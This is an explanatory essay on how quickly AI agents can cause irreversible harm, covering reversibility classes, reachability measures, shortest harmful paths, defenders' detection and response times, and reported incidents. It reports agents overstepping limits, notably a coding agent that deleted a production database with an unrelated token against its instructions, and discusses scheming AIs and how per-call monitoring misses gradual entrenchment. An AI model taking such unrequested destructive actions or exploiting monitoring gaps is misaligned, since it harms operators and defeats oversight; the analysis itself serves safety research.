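# How Much Time and How Many Actions Irreversible AI Harms Need

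## The question, and what makes a harm irreversible

An AI agent with the right permissions can delete the only copy of a company's database in seconds, with a single command. Taking lasting control of an institution, such as a bank or a ministry, appears to need months of sustained work involving many people.

Both outcomes may be irreversible, but they give the people who oversee AI systems very different opportunities to intervene. Nobody can interrupt a command that finishes before anyone has read it, so protections must already be in place, mainly restricted permissions and separate backups. A campaign that takes several months gives colleagues and auditors many chances to notice and reverse it, provided they recognise what is happening.

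This contrast raises two questions. Which irreversible harms can an agent cause within a single run, from the moment it starts a task until it stops? And is destruction always the faster route to irreversible harm, or could an agent sometimes gain lasting power just as quickly? The answers bear on a wider dispute in AI safety, because some accounts of catastrophe involve an AI that pursues the same goal across many separate runs. A catastrophe within one run would not require the goal to carry over to the next.

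### Agents, actions and episodes

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, rather than only producing text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents in nearly the same way and gives running code and sending messages to other agents as examples of actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) also requires the system to carry out multi-step plans with observable side effects, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions.

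An action is one tool call by an agent, such as a command, a payment or a sent message. Zhai and colleagues describe a run as a sequence of four kinds of event: reasoning by the agent, actions by the agent, observations from the environment, and revisions from the user. Of the two things the agent does, only acting changes the outside world. Reasoning changes the agent's working context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point. The number of actions therefore shows how many times an agent could do damage, but not how much, because one command can start a script that alters thousands of files.

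An episode is one continuous run of an agent on one task, from its start until it stops. The word has another meaning in machine learning. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, uses it for roughly the span of time that training actively pressures a model to optimise over. Training adjusts a model in response to rewards, and consequences that arrive after the last adjustment cannot influence training. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, an episode in this sense could last at most six months and might be far shorter.

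Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode" (Section 2.2.1 of "Scheming AIs")*, calls this span the "incentivized episode". He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural-looking unit, such as one game of chess, that developers choose and reward at its end. The two can differ, as he shows with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day really is a separate episode, training should teach the agent to take the point, and he reports that simple versions of one common training method do so. Agents trained with another method, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away, even though the designers had set the training to ignore rewards from later days. Carlsmith concedes that the incentivized episode is tricky to define precisely. One reader replied that the concept is confused and that some of his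 conclusions about goals that extend beyond the episode do not follow from it.

"Episode" on its own means the run. A run may be longer or much shorter than the model's training episode. Carlsmith's schemers have goals that extend beyond the training episode, but this alone doesn't determine how many runs they would need to act on those goals.

### Irreversibility depends on who can repair the damage

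Whether an action is irreversible depends not only on the action but also on the state of the system at the time and the people or programs able to repair it. Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer records. If the company has a backup from the previous night and an engineer has permission to restore it, the company loses a day's entries and some working time. The same command would permanently destroy the records if the only backup was on the same storage and was deleted with them.

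An irreversible harm is damage that nobody with authority over the affected thing can repair or adequately make good. If an agent cannot recover a file but an administrator in the same organisation can do so in minutes, the harm is reversible. Making good includes compensation, so a refund settles a mistaken charge even though the original payment still took place.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports small experiments showing that whether an action can be undone can depend on the state of the system. In one, the researchers typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own function. Plain text boxes came back complete in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. When the page had saved every keystroke locally, no text was lost in any of them. The browsers also differed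 in set-up, so the results can't be used to rank them, but they show that closing a tab is reversible in some cases and not in others.

Their file experiments add time as a factor. An agent edited a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy recovered the original file exactly but erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the test. Merging the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits fell on the same line, the procedure stopped and left the file as it was. A recovery window can therefore close while the backup is still intact, because other people have built on the altered version.

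### Five classes of action, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi wanted software to judge how recoverable an action is before an agent takes it. They propose five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely the agent may proceed. They applied the classes to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Tools |
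|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no external state | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has observed | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time | 39 |
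| R4, irreversible | No recovery: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and similar effects | Never act autonomously | 115 |

Reading from a database is R0. Recording a change in Git, a system that keeps the history of software files, is R1 because a standard command undoes it. Creating a database table is R2 because removing the table can leave a small internal remnant. Closing a browser tab is R3 in the registry, and a database command that overwrites records is R4.

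Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three requirements:

1. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal, meaning the actor whose authority is in question, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can satisfy the first requirement but not the other two, because it may show exactly what an agent changed without giving anyone a way to change it back.

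The third requirement explains why a backup cannot undo disclosure. Restoring a machine to an earlier state does not change what other people have learned, and they may copy the information or act on it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An organisation that uses their classifier may lower the class of other actions if it documents a reason, but it may not lower the class of a disclosure. Once an agent has read data in a session, an optional guard also assigns R4 to any later call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

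An action can be rated R4 without causing irreversible harm. For example, a friendly greeting to a customer is R4 but harms nobody. The classifier also gives R4 to any tool it does not recognise, as a precaution. R3 covers a good deal of damage that a person with the right authority can repair, and this damage counts as irreversible harm only if the repair fails.

About a fifth of the registry is rated R4, as are 57% of the 203 tools that change anything. These counts need similar care because Waghmare and Sufi drafted the ratings with AI assistance and still describe them as drafts. The only human check was Sufi's review of 150 tools. He rated 148 of them, 139 by approving, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the registry on 75 of the 148 (51%), were higher on 67, and were lower on six.

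That is weak support for any individual label, so the five definitions are more useful than the tally. It does not mean that half the registry is wrong, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool and so gave the contested middle classes far more weight than they have in the whole registry. The direction of the disagreement is more informative. Sufi placed 65 tools in R4, while the registry had placed only 34 of the sampled tools there. Waghmare and Sufi attribute part of the difference to unsettled assumptions, chiefly about whether an automatic notification to an outsider counts as disclosure and who can carry out the recovery.

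### Where other classifications agree and differ

Zhai and colleagues study a different problem, what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working, but they similarly sort actions into four classes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety check that searches for a way to undo each proposed tool call before the agent makes it, and uses five tiers.

| Effect of the action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
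|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | R0 | Idempotent | Not scored |
| Exact undo | R1 | Reversible | T1, or T2 while a stated condition holds |
| Acceptable substitute at a cost | R2 | Compensable | T3 |
| Repair only through a human or outside process | R3 | No separate class | No separate class |
| No repair | R4 | Irreversible | T4 (uses something up) and T5 (effect outside the system) |

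Zhai and colleagues formally define an action $a$ as reversible if some action $a^{-1}$ exists such that doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world exactly as it was. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but another action can bring the world to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. Their formula for the harmless class requires that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. That alone is too weak, since deleting a file also meets that requirement. They exclude such cases with a separate condition that the action leaves the world unchanged.

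They use these definitions to derive a limit that no improvement in the agent can remove. If a user's new instructions conflict with a compensable action already taken, someone must bear the burden of compensating for it. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy them. For example, even a more capable model cannot unsend a delivered email. Changing the tools or the order of work can change the outcome, for example by adding an option to cancel or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

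Kang and colleagues score each undo step between 0 and 1 and give the whole sequence the score of its weakest step, so a sequence with nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0 scores 0. This suits the study of minimum times and action counts, because harmless actions do not offset an irreversible one. The check had mixed results as a practical safeguard. It raised the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and task area on a customer-service benchmark, though Kang and colleagues point out that this score does not directly measure prevented harm.

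The sources disagree about sent emails, the most common example. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat an email to an outsider as irreversible, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Under the definition of irreversible harm, the answer depends on the email's content. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked medical record. Any count of irreversible actions will depend heavily on how sent emails are classified.

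### Measuring how much an action puts out of reach

Sorting actions into classes shows whether someone can undo them, but not how much is lost if nobody can. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. They wanted agents to avoid needless damage while pursuing a goal. An agent told to make an omelette has to break some eggs, but an agent crossing a room should walk around a vase instead of knocking it over.

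An earlier approach penalised an agent for making some reference state, such as the starting state, unreachable. Its flaw is that every irreversible action receives the maximum penalty. An agent that has broken one vase has nothing further to lose by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss over all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

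Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $S$ is the set of all states. $R(x; y)$ measures how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, it is the probability that the agent, acting as well as it can, ever reaches $y$.

A room with three vases, which an agent can break but not mend, has eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts the four states with that vase intact out of reach, so the new measure is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one state reachable, and the measure rises to 7/8. The older measure gives 1 in both cases. However, each further broken vase adds less to the new measure, and even in a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach. Treating every state as equally important simplifies the mathematics but does not match real losses.

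The choice of baseline needs as much thought as the choice of measure. Comparing the present with the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test environment, this led the agent to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted can lead the agent to rescue a vase for the reward and then put it back in danger. Krakovna and colleagues compare the present with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action, and they follow both versions forward to catch delayed effects. This combination avoided all the bad incentives they tested for, though only in small grid worlds.

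Relative reachability can miss harms that involve power because it measures only what the agent itself can still reach. An agent that changes every password in an organisation can change them all back, so the measure registers almost no loss, even though the staff have lost access to nearly everything. Krakovna and colleagues also test a related measure, attainable utility, which looks at how well the agent could do on a range of different goals. It counts gains as well as losses, so it would detect an agent's growing control. But neither measure is based on what the people locked out can still reach, which is where the definition of irreversible harm starts. A deletion with no backup puts the records out of everyone's reach, whereas entrenchment, which means making a position of power so secure that others can no longer remove it, can leave every option open to whoever holds the power and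 close them for everybody else.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available figure for actual use comes from Anthropic, which sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface for developers. About 0.8% appeared irreversible when classified by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic checked the results against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the calls. The figures cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and the classifier could not distinguish real use from security tests and other simulations.

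The figure is far below the one-fifth of tools that Waghmare and Sufi rate R4. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the raters and the tools differ, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, and coding agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. An agent may have a tool for irreversible actions and rarely use it.

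The small share of irreversible calls is weak evidence about severity. The 0.8% figure gives an email to one customer the same weight as the destruction of a company's records, and the deletion incidents that drew public attention involved very few commands. Anthropic notes that a single error can have significant consequences. The rate is also per call, while an agent may make hundreds of calls in one run. If irreversible calls were randomly distributed, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. They almost certainly are not, since customer-service agents send far more messages than coding agents do, but the calculation shows that a low rate per call can mean a high chance per run.

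Anthropic could examine these calls only one at a time because it had no reliable way to join them into sessions. It could do so for its own coding agent, whose run lengths it measured separately. The method would therefore count no irreversible actions in a series of individually reversible steps, such as creating a new account and then gaining a wider permission, even if together they gave the agent control that nobody could take back. This makes the method much better at finding sudden destruction than a gradual gain in power.

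### Irreversible disruption in European law

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm. Only one kind has to be irreversible, the "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" in point (b). The other three are death or serious harm to health, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

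The Act does not explain when a disruption is irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for providers of high-risk AI systems, lists the following signs:

- operators must rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available
- water, soil or air is contaminated
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost and nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them
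- a critical point such as a power substation is out of service and repair or replacement would take years
- a satellite is lost and its replacement would typically take years.

The European Commission put this text out for consultation until 7 November 2025, so the list is a draft interpretation and not settled law, though it is a practical one. The entry on records comes close to the R1 test because it depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state. The entry on substations goes further and treats damage as irreversible because repairs take years, even though engineers can eventually complete them. This fits the broader definition of irreversible harm, since a new substation does not undo what people suffered while they waited for it.

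A provider has up to 15 days to report most serious incidents, but no more than two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Two days may be too short to find out whether recovery is possible, and the draft tells providers to send an initial report if they do not yet know. General-purpose AI models with systemic risk have a separate reporting duty, which the draft does not cover.

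Point (b) fits destructive harms well. But if an AI system helped someone entrench control over a ministry while every service kept running, it would disrupt no infrastructure, so the incident would have to qualify under the point on fundamental rights.

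## How to work out the minimum time and number of actions

The minimum time for a harm has three parts. Access is the time an agent needs to obtain the accounts, permissions or physical reach that the harm requires. Preparation covers everything else that must happen before the harmful act becomes possible, such as writing software or buying materials. The final act causes the damage. For any one route to the harm,

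$$T = T_{\text{access}} + T_{\text{preparation}} + T_{\text{final act}}$$

Most harms have several possible routes. The minimum time is that of the fastest route, so slowing the others does not change it. Security researchers do the same calculation with attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into basic steps. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) adds up the times of the steps in each attack and takes the smallest total.

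Standing access can reduce the first two terms to zero. If a company has already given an agent administrator rights over its database, and the harmful act is an ordinary command, only the final act remains. The company may have spent weeks connecting the agent to its systems, but it did that work for its own purposes before the episode began. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites two such failures from a list by Microsoft's AI Red Team, and in neither does the agent have to break in anywhere or build anything. In one, an agent deletes a whole database table when a user asks it to "get rid of" a single record. In the other, an agent working for a personnel department dismisses an employee when a manager wanted only advice.

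An agent that already has access may still need time to prepare. For example, an agent in full control of a laboratory's equipment still has to wait for cells to grow.

### Four measures that are easy to confuse

People describe how long a task is in at least four ways:

- clock time, from the first step to the last
- the number of actions
- skilled human working time, the hours a competent person would need, which is also the unit of the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR publishes
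- the longest chain of steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the one before.

Two invented tasks show how far these can diverge.

| Task | Clock time | Actions | Skilled human working time | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close 1,000 customer accounts, one call each | About 17 minutes at one second per call | 1,000 | About 17 hours at one minute each | 1 step |
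| Change who controls a company's bank account, with a five-day check by the bank | Five days | 3 | 10 minutes | 3 steps |

The account closures take more actions and more human working time than the change at the bank, but none of them depends on another, so a hundred agents could finish them in ten seconds. The change at the bank takes five days, even though it needs only ten minutes of work.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so the length of the run was a very poor guide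 to the damage.

### Why speed and parallel work do not remove waiting

A faster model shortens only the computation in a task. If an operation needs two hours of computation and five days of waiting, a hundredfold increase in speed cuts the computation to 72 seconds, but the operation still takes just over five days. Adding agents has a similar limit. They can place a thousand orders at once, but delivery takes as long as before, and someone selling a large shareholding must still find buyers.

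In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the benefits AI might bring, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, assumes that very capable systems would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He still expects major projects to have an "irreducible minimum" duration, because cells, animals, hardware and communication with people proceed at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He adds that some constraints loosen over time, for example when researchers find a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal trial.

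Amodei counts laws and people's consent among the limits, and he notes that an aligned AI would not want to break them. A harmful agent might, so a minimum time that rests on a rule is less secure than one that rests on biology or transport. For example, an agent could save five days by tricking a bank employee into skipping a five-day check, but it could not use deception to make bacteria divide faster.

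Experiments with teams of agents give indirect support for the limit on parallel work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, the best team design scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which earlier steps constrain later ones, every team design scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These results are scores, not completion times, and the fixed budget left each team member with less computation than an agent working alone. They show that coordination adds overhead. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found such overhead, with added agents improving efficiency at first and then bringing diminishing returns.

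### The minimum number of actions as a shortest path

A decision process is a mathematical model with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The minimum number of actions is the length of the shortest path from the starting state $s_0$ to a state from which nobody can get the original back.

Let $G$ be the set of states that the people with authority over the affected thing would accept as the original or as an adequate replacement. $R_H(s; G)$ is those people's best chance of ever getting from state $s$ to any state in $G$, which applies the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues to them instead of to the agent. The irreversible states and the minimum number of actions are then

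$$B = \{\, s : R_H(s; G) = 0 \,\}$$

$$n_{\min} = \min\{\, n : \text{some sequence of } n \text{ agent actions can lead from } s_0 \text{ into } B \,\}$$

If a database and its only backup are on the same storage, one command that wipes the storage leads into $B$, so $n_{\min}$ is 1. If the backup is elsewhere but the agent's account can delete it, $n_{\min}$ is 2. If deleting the backup requires a different administrator's credentials, the path also includes every step needed to get them, and access time is no longer zero.

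The answer depends on three choices, the most important of which is what to count as one action. A single call can start a whole script, so a more powerful tool reduces $n_{\min}$ without changing the damage and often without saving much clock time.

We must also decide how small a chance of repair still counts. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action weakly reversible if, whichever outcome occurs, some plan might lead back to the earlier state, and strongly reversible if the plan can end only in that state. A one-in-a-million chance of recovering a deleted file would meet the weak test, so in practice it makes sense to replace the zero in the definition of $B$ with a small threshold.

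The third choice is the baseline. The starting state is a poor baseline when other people keep changing things, so $G$ should describe what people would have had if the agent had not acted, including the day's new orders and messages.

Security analysts already use a measure of this kind. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) describes the shortest attack path, which is the smallest number of steps from an attacker's starting point to the target. The measure assumes that attackers prefer the least effort and that every step carries some risk of detection. According to the same paper, it can be too coarse. For example, a single noisy step may expose an attacker sooner than ten quiet ones. The shortest path is a lower limit on the number of steps and does not predict what an agent will do.

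### How many actions an agent that makes mistakes will need

An agent can follow the shortest path only if every step works. Real agents make errors and retry, so their runs are longer. Wang and colleagues distinguish a task's required length from its realised length and note that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. Estimates based on logs of past runs therefore tend to be higher than the true minimum.

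When outcomes are uncertain, there is more than one sensible way to count actions. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) distinguishes the strategy with the lowest expected path length from one that keeps the path short with high probability. Expected length is a poor measure when an attempt can fail permanently, for example because staff notice it and revoke the agent's access for good. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) explains that the standard theory rules out such failures by assuming the goal stays reachable from every state. If every strategy carries some risk of permanent failure, the expected number of actions is infinite, even when the shortest path has three steps. A more useful measure is the number of actions needed for, say, a 50% chance of success.

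Suppose a harm requires 32 steps and an agent completes each one correctly 95% of the time. If the results are independent and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of completing all of them is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

With up to three independent tries, a step fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. The chance of completing the whole sequence becomes

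$$(1 - 0.05^3)^{32} \approx 0.996$$

Retries raise the success rate from 19% to about 99.6%, and the agent needs only about 34 actions on average instead of 32. If every error sends the agent back to the first step, it needs about 83 actions on average to get 32 successes in a row.

Both percentages assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue. A second try may fail for the same reason as the first, such as a missing permission or a mistaken belief about the system. If one step in a hundred is blocked whatever the agent tries, retries can't lift the success rate for 32 steps above about 72%. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent, running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Task difficulty may explain part of that gap, since harder tasks make both a first failure and eventual failure more likely.

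Errors can also affect later steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after their first error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the independence formula predicts about 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. This shortfall did not occur in every model. The average over all ten models on long tasks was 50.5%, above the roughly 34% that the formula gives from their average on short ones.

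The largest departure in the other direction is in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks when they were given separately. At that rate, it would be expected to complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the test checked only the final task and the earlier results it depended on. Wan and colleagues also suggest that ability is correlated within a run, so a model that handles the early tasks in a given system usually handles the later ones. Such correlation makes a long chain more likely to succeed than the 19% calculation implies. If repeated tries are also correlated, retries help less than the 99.6% calculation implies.

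Retries can also do damage, because an agent that resends a payment after the confirmation is lost may pay twice. Wang and colleagues report a benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated an external effect in 53% of trials. A harm that requires 32 unnoticed steps may also be detected at the first failed login.

When an agent causes harm by accident rather than by searching for a path to it, the relevant quantity is the risk at each step of entering an irreversible state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the chance of having avoided such states after $t$ steps as the product of $(1 - \varepsilon)$ over all steps, where $\varepsilon$ is the risk at each one. Wang and colleagues add the possibility of repair in a simple model with invented numbers. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly.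 Without repair, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% of runs avoid it.

### The defender's clock

Whether a harm takes long enough to stop depends on how quickly somebody else can act. Let $L$ be the time left between the first visible step and the end of the final act, $D$ the time people or systems need to notice, and $R$ the time they need to respond. They can stop the harm if

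$$L > D + R$$

If they are too late, they can still undo the damage when the recovery window is longer than $D + R$, where $R$ is now the time a repair takes.

This comparison comes from time-based security, which Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) presented as a set of formulas for practitioners. His rule is $P > D + R$, where $P$ is how long a protective device holds out, $D$ is the time taken to detect an attack, and $R$ is the time taken to respond. In a later article, Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so $P$ is zero. The alarm takes one second and the police take about two minutes, which gives robbers 121 seconds inside, a total he calls the exposure.

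In his network example, detection takes ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to reach a computer, and the fix takes two minutes, for a total exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. These are round figures for illustration, and he mentions that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. the following Monday.

Designers of secure buildings count time in a similar way. A US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, starts timing both the intruder and the guards when a sensor goes off, and it values barriers for the delay they add after that. If an intruder spends an hour getting through an outer wall with no sensor, the guards gain no extra time. For the same reason, $L$ starts at the first visible step, not at the beginning of the operation.

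The following invented cases use Schwartau's 9 minutes and 10 seconds for a deletion that takes 20 seconds. For an operation that lasts five days, they assume staff notice it one day after the first visible step and need two more days to shut it down.

| Case | Time left after first visible step | Detection plus response | Can people stop it? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second deletion, no separate backup | 20 seconds | 9 min 10 s | No | No, there is no recovery window |
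| 20-second deletion, separate backup kept for 30 days | 20 seconds | 9 min 10 s | No | Yes, if they notice in time to restore it |
| Five-day operation, visible from the start | 5 days | 3 days | Yes, with 2 days to spare | Only needed for damage already done |
| Five-day operation, visible after 3 days | 2 days | 3 days | No, they are a day late | Depends on the harm |

The defenders would have to be more than 27 times faster to interrupt the deletion. The backup extends the recovery window from zero to 30 days, but it doesn't help them interrupt the deletion. If restoring the data takes four hours, the company loses only the entries made since the last backup. If the table holds archived records that nobody opens for six weeks, the backup expires before anyone notices the deletion, and the loss is permanent.

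In the five-day cases, whether the operation succeeds depends on when it becomes visible. Stopping it on the third day does not reverse everything. If the agent sent confidential files to an outsider on the second day, it is already too late to undo that disclosure.

Schwartau's network example excludes insiders, but an agent with standing access is in effect an insider. Its commands come from an approved account, so an alarm designed for intruders may never go off. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that other agents are poor substitutes for an alarm. They had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used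 to estimate how often agents catch mistakes in time.

When the final act takes seconds, the check has to come before it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that holds an agent's next tool call if required information, evidence or permission is missing. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It also interfered with some legitimate work, with usability ranging from 75% to 92% on tasks the agent had permission to carry out.

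## Harms done in seconds: deleted data, payments and messages

An agent that already has access can delete data, pay money or send a message in a single action, so the harm takes only as long as that action. Whether the harm is permanent depends on copies, delays and legal remedies outside the agent's control.

| | Deletion | Payment | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access presupposed | Rights to delete the data and its backups | Authority over an account, or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet | A channel to outsiders and, for a leak, something confidential |
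| Fewest actions | 1 if the data and backups share storage | 1 | 1 |
| Time for the final act | Seconds to minutes | Seconds on the fastest systems | Seconds |
| When recovery ends | When the last usable copy is gone | When no bank, court or recipient will return the money | For a secret, when an outsider reads or copies it |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that those businesses relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes four steps:

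1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it came across a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage held by the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password between programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
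4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so a single request removed both. The whole process was longer because it included a search before the deletion, but Crane gives no duration for that search.

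The token counts as standing access because the agent could use it immediately. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know it could also delete storage. He says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its employee Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but he concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

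Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This reply is weak evidence about the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The case does show that a written rule did not stop a request that the token allowed.

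Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. In the meantime, he restored a three-month-old backup. When customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

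On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion request had made the backups look unavailable. Some of the delay occurred because a support engineer had assumed somebody was already working on the request, a Railway spokeswoman told Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

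The deletion therefore looked irreversible for about three days, but the data turned out to be recoverable. The disruption to the rental companies that Saturday could not be undone.

Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. This is a large improvement, but a volume deleted at the start of the 64-hour weekend in Schwartau's example would still be permanently lost 16 hours before the weekend ended.

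### Fast deletions can be reversible, and slow ones permanent

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test area contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, though only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It deleted around 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the list as it scrolled past.

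The deletion also destroyed the stored file contents and history in the project's local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents, and the developer had no remote copy. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* explains, citing the product's documentation, that Claude Code's undo function covers edits made with the agent's own editing tools but not files deleted by shell commands. The story comes from a single post, which its writer has since deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

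William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He later recovered the files from Dropbox, which keeps copies online, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports. In both cases an agent deleted originals during a routine task, but only Baude's files also existed somewhere else.

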